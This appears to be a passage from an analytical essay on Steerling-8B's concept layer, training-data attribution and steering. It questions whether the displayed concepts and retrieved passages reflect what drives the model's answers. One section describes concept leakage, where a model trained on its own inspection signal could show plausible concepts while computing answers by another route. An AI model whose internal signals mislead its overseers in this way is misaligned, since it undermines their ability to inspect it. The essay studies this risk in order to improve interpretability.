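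Matching wording does not show that a document influenced the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the program retrieved ten documents with the same wording. Removing any one of them would leave at least nine others. A page that gave the date in different words could have influenced the model just as much, but the search would miss it. A long, rare match is stronger evidence of influence, but the influence is still a guess until someone retrains the model without the matching documents.

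A match can also come from a page about something else. Before Liu and colleagues tuned the settings, a human expert rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3, and that of the top five at 1.43. They suggest that users open the original web page and judge its reliability. This is a sensible way to check a fact, whether or not the page influenced the model.

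### Steerling-8B: a sum of concepts

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model for text, which fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Just before the output, it splits its representation h into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = W_y^{\top}\hat k + W_y^{\top}\hat u + W_y^{\top}\varepsilon .$$

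The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. The second, û, is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered during training. The third, ε, is the residual. Since the output layer W is linear, the score ℓ of each possible token y splits into contributions from these three parts.

As in PRISM, the residual makes the sum exact whatever the concepts mean, and sending h straight to the output layer would produce the same text. An earlier design, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no residual and no direct path from h to the output, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". The Guide Labs team tested this stricter design on models with about 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the June 2026 technical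 report on Steerling-8B. Accuracy on one standard benchmark levelled off at around 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it, so the team kept the residual.

The labels come from an automatic system. A language model tagged 44 million passages, a program grouped the tags into concepts, and a second model then labelled the whole training set. Each label applies to a passage and not to a particular word. If k_{c,t} is the activation of concept c at token t, training compares the passage's label with

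$$p_c = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1 - k_{c,t}),$$

the probability that the concept appears at least once. For the sentence "Alice likes ice cream", with the label "dessert", this part of the training objective is equally happy with an activation at "Alice" or at "cream". Guide Labs reports that the model detects labelled concepts with an AUROC of 96.2, but good detection does not show that a concept is active at the right word, or that it affects the next one.

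On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Both other models used at least twice as much computing power in training, so the differences don't measure how much the concept layer lowers accuracy. Ismail and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer, and found only a small gap in accuracy.

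### Do the labelled concepts drive the answer?

If developers train a model's concepts to match labels, the model could learn to activate "law" on legal text while computing its answer in some other way. The displayed concepts would look sensible but have little to do with the answer. Developers who train a model on the signal they use to inspect it risk making the signal look better without making it more informative.

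Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from the concepts, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This ablation is good evidence that the model does not rely mostly on the residual at the last step.

The 84% figure needs more care. It adds the absolute sizes of the labelled and discovered contributions, then divides by the total including the residual. These two invented cases give the same result:

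| Labelled concepts | Discovered concepts | Residual | Token's score | Reported concept share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 5.0 | −3.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 84% |

In the first case, the concepts with readable labels supply only a tenth of the score. In the second, the two kinds of concept partly cancel each other out, and the residual supplies half of what is left.

The first case may be closer to reality. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Labelled concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% at each token, and discovered concepts for most of the rest. For "popular", the most active labelled concept had the top words "popular" and "famous", but for "Python" it was a concept about type names in computer code. One sentence is a tiny sample, but it shows why removing the residual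 can't settle the objection, because the other route could run through the discovered concepts. A more direct test would remove the discovered concepts and keep the labelled ones.

Guide Labs' researchers call this risk concept leakage. To reduce it, they sometimes replace the model's own labelled activations with the correct labels during training, before the model predicts the text. In a trial on small models, they either kept doing this half the time or phased it out completely. Both groups predicted text equally well, but they differed when a language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words most strongly associated with each concept fitted its label. The average was about 3.7 for models that kept the replacements and 2.6 for those that phased them out. So a model can lose much of the match between concepts and labels with no visible loss of ability. For Steerling-8B itself, the researchers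 phased out the replacements only in the final stage of training, and the average rating was still 3.77.

Steering, which means pushing the model towards or away from a concept, gives more mixed evidence. If concepts drive the output, adding a concept's direction to the model's internal representations should change what it writes. Guide Labs tested this on a late checkpoint with 72 concepts. Steering brought out the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of concepts, apparently less common ones, never became active however strongly the model was steered.

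The team then trained the model to respond to steering. One new objective rewarded it for activating the added concept, and another for using words associated with that concept. The concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. This makes steering more useful, but the improvement is weak evidence about ordinary answers because the team had trained the model to respond this way.

In a safety experiment in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), suppressing concepts and copying in the activation pattern of a refusal cut harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The same caution applies here, because copying a refusal's whole pattern could produce a refusal even if the individual labels were wrong.

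The concepts enter the sum, and changing them changes the text. No one has proven that the labelled concepts account for most of an ordinary answer, and Morishige's small test suggests that they do not.

### Steerling-8B: the training passages

Guide Labs has used "training data attribution" for two different displays. In February, it showed how the concepts in a passage were spread over sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia. The company presented this as showing where the model's knowledge "originates", but a passage about gene editing would point to sources that discuss genetics whether or not the model had learned the particular claim there. Any other passage with the same concepts would presumably get the same breakdown.

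By March, the company was retrieving individual passages, which it described as documents that had "shaped" the answer. Its post pairs the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" with a page about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th, and the opening of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational with text about disproving statements by counterexample. Each excerpt shares a subject with the model's output, but neither contains the fact or the proof.

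The technical report explains how the search works:

1. A separate embedding model, adapted from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns each of about 11 billion training passages into 1,024 numbers.
2. Steerling-8B processes a passage of its own answer, and the program averages the resulting representations into a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small network translates this list into the embedding model's 1,024 numbers.
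4. The program returns the training passages whose numbers are most similar.

The third step matters most for what the trace means. Guide Labs trained the small network to reproduce what the embedding model would have computed from the same passage. If it did so perfectly, the search would depend only on the passage's words, and would return the same results whether Steerling-8B, another model or a person had written them.

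The team's own definition requires similarity under the model's own encoder, but they acknowledge that the index comes from a different model. In their accuracy test, the search found 96.8% of 1,000 indexed passages among its top ten results. This test checks that the search engine works, but doesn't measure whether the passages influenced anything.

The technical report is much more careful on that point than the earlier posts. In it, the Guide Labs team calls the method a "proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account" and says that it does not estimate the effect of removing a training example. Plant and Guo (2026) are similarly modest in *Introducing Clarity*, saying that Clarity's panel shows the training passages "most similar" to the selected part of an answer. They demonstrate steering but report no test that removes training examples. No title on Guide Labs' list of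 posts up to late October 2026 announces such a test.

The retrieved passages visibly resemble the answer, usually in subject rather than wording. The model does not use them to calculate the answer, and whether they influenced it through training has not been tested. The AirRep experiments are a reason not to assume they did, since ordinary similarity was a poor predictor of the effects of retraining.

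Retraining Steerling-8B to check a single answer would be impractical, since the main training run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours. But Guide Labs has also trained many much smaller models with the same concept layer. It could take one of these, remove the top-ranked passages for a set of answers from its training data, and retrain it several times. It could then compare the results with those from removing the same number of random passages on the same subjects.
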